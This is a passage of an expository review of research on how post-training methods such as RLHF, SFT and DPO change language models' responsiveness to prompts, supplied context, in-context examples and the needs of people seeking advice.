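In the earlier example, 60% of raters preferred one answer, and ordinary training with β at 0.1 made the model give that answer 98.3% of the time. If the preferred answer is individualist and the target is an even split between perspectives, its frequency falls to 88.4% when λ is 0.1 and to 60% when λ is 0.9. The correction changes only how often each perspective appears, so among individualist answers, training still favours those with the highest rewards exactly as ordinary RLHF does.

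The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses two judge models. One selects the prompts to which the target applies, and the other rates the stance of eight sampled answers to each. Training then compares the pooled ratings with the target. In two trial runs, the researchers rewarded one side of one dimension and set a target for another. The default on the rewarded dimension rose from 43% to 97% in one run and from 82% to 91% in the other. On the other dimension, the KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 and from 1.12 to 0.67.

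A model can match the target without giving each user a perspective that suits them. Because the ratings are pooled, it could match the target by always giving individualist answers about travel and collectivist ones about school, whoever was asking. The researchers have not yet tested whether the method preserves steerability.

### Training on answers of one length

Narrow training data doesn't always make a model ignore instructions. In an experiment on "window shifting", researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4.1 on 500 answers that were either all fairly short or all long. They sometimes added a length request to the training prompts, and this request could contradict the actual length of the answers. After training, they asked the model for replies ranging from brief to exhaustive.

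The table shows how much average length varied across these requests, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. Halving the length of every answer would not change this figure, so a fall means that relative length depends less on the request. The figure was 0.81 before training.

| Length requested in the training prompts | After training on fairly short answers | After training on long answers |
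|---|---|---|
| No request | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Short | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Medium | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Long | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Very long | 0.29 | 0.58 |

Training on fairly short answers whose prompts didn't request a length left the model as responsive to length requests as before. Pairing similar answers with requests for very long ones removed most of that responsiveness. Training on long answers showed the same pattern, with responsiveness lowest when the prompts asked for short ones. Training examples that contradict their prompts apparently teach a model that the request doesn't matter.

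Such training also changed the length of the model's answers in general. When the training answers were a quarter as long as the request would normally produce, the model's answers to all requests became about half as long on average. But the shortest answers from this training were no shorter than those from ordinary fine-tuning plus a request for brevity, probably because the model had become less responsive to the request.

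The training prompts in the cultural-value experiments named no perspective either, yet after training, prompts could no longer steer the model's multiple-choice answers. That training was much more intensive, with three passes through the data and the same side correct every time. The steering test also recorded only the winning answer, so it could miss a partial response to an instruction, whereas measuring length can reveal one.

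### Using facts supplied in the prompt

A prompt can also contain information that should override what the model remembers, such as a company's new price list. According to Dierking and colleagues, Goyal and colleagues found that models' reliance on such information first rises and then falls during instruction tuning. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports their explanation that many training examples have answers the model already knows, so training on them strengthens its reliance on memory. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that few examples in three instruction-tuning datasets depend on supplied text. Marking those examples during training improved the model's later use of such text.

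Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, compared the effects of SFT, DPO and RLVR on this ability. They tested Llama and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets. In two of these, the supplied text contradicts the facts, so a model can give the expected answer only by using the text. For each feature of the text, they calculated an AUROC, which here measures how well the feature predicts whether the model will use the text.

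SFT made all the models more likely to use a text if it was short and fluent and shared many words with the question. But in the one model whose training the researchers followed step by step, accuracy didn't improve as the model became more sensitive to these features.

In Llama 3.2 1B, DPO returned these sensitivities to about their level before SFT, but in Llama 3.1 8B it strengthened the preference for texts that resembled the question. Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute this to the preference data. In the larger model's data, the chosen answers shared noticeably more words with the question than the rejected ones did, while in the smaller model's data the difference was slight. The models also differ in size, and the pattern was less consistent on the third dataset, which involves checking claims. RLVR mostly preserved the direction of DPO's changes.

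Whether a model uses a price list should not depend on how well the list is written. DPO made the smaller model less sensitive to the quality of the writing, so its behaviour became more appropriate.

### Explicit requests and unstated cues

Strong evidence contradicts the idea that post-training generally makes models less responsive to prompts. Before post-training became common, people usually had to show a base model several examples of a task before it would do the task reliably. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) cites three studies from 2022 in which instruction-tuned models without examples did better than base models with them. As described earlier, Llama 2 Chat also responded to word limits in prompts by giving much shorter answers.

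Sorensen and colleagues then showed models a few outputs from one source, such as one person's survey answers, and had them predict the next. The model has to work out what the source is like from these examples rather than from instructions. Across three model families, the finished model was significantly less accurate than its base model in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. On tests of general ability, where examples mainly bring out knowledge the model already has, the finished models did better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2.

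Many of the losses were small. For example, Gemma's accuracy in predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey fell from 42.1% to 40.4%. The comparison also covers all of post-training, so it can't isolate the effect of the preference stage.

One explanation Sorensen and colleagues suggest is that instruction tuning gives models strong priors that examples can't easily override. This could happen even as models get better at following explicit requests. The nurse in an earlier example asks about a vaccine and needs only the interval between doses. Suppose the base model's odds of giving a full explanation are 3 to 1, and the word "nurse" multiplies the odds of a brief answer by 6. Training raises the odds of a full explanation to 50 to 1 and leaves the effect of "nurse" unchanged, but an explicit request for just the interval now multiplies the odds of a brief answer by 5,000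 instead of 30.

| What the user writes | Brief answers before training | Brief answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 25% | 2% |
| The question, mentioning being a nurse | 67% | 11% |
| The question, asking for just the interval | 91% | 99% |

The model follows the explicit request more often, but the hint now raises the share of brief answers by only 9 percentage points instead of 42. This model would seem more responsive to people who know what to ask for and less responsive to those who expect it to infer what they need from their situation.

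Sorensen and colleagues propose a remedy called Spectrum Tuning, a form of SFT on many series of outputs, each from one person or process. The model learns to adjust its predictions as it sees more of a series. On new tasks, the tuned model's accuracy matched or exceeded the base model's in 13 of 15 comparisons.

### Does advice fit the person asking?

People who ask for advice rarely say whether they need comfort, a challenge or practical help. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model replies to 1,280 situations described on Reddit. Human replies were supportive and constructive in 46% of cases, against 91% to nearly 100% for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The popular human replies weren't always good advice, but they varied with the kind of situation.

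The researchers then followed this supportive style through the training of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model. The style made up 27% of the base model's replies, 70% after SFT, 78% after DPO and 74% in the finished model, so most of the increase came from SFT. This is evidence of a shift toward reassurance, not of lost sensitivity. The base model's replies were more varied but didn't fit the person any better, and at every stage the approach taken in the model's replies agreed with that of the human replies only slightly better than chance.

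Telling the finished model which approach to take helped only a little. In about 8% of the situations where the human reply had challenged the person, at least one of the model's six attempts was a constructive challenge. Giving the model ratings of the human reply's approach, or a reconstructed rationale for that reply, raised this share to about 22%.

The cues were nevertheless available to the model. A probe of its internal activity before it replied identified whether the situation called for comfort, a challenge or practical help with 65% accuracy, but the model's replies took the fitting approach only 31% of the time. When the situation called for a challenge, the figures were 75% and 5%. A probe given only the model's initial representation of the words reached 60% overall, so much of this information was in the wording itself, and the model may not have used it.

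Training on human replies brought back the variety, but supportive replies often became indulgent and challenging ones cynical. Experienced advice-givers ranked these models above the original only about a quarter of the time. A better method started with SFT on those of the model's own replies that took the same approach as the human reply. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the quality of the advice, as scored by another model that didn't see the human reply. The share of replies with the fitting approach rose from 31% to 45%, and part of that gain came from the reinforcement learning. Training against a reward can therefore make a model more sensitive to the person's situation, even when the reward doesn't specify an approach.

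In a second study, 159 people compared this model's advice with the original's. They ranked this model's advice higher 56% of the time for how likely it was to help in the long term, but only 49.5% of the time for what the person would want right now, and they rated it as somewhat more harmful. Preference data usually record how people judge an answer just after reading it, and such judgements would have shown no advantage for this model, even though its advice fitted people's situations better.
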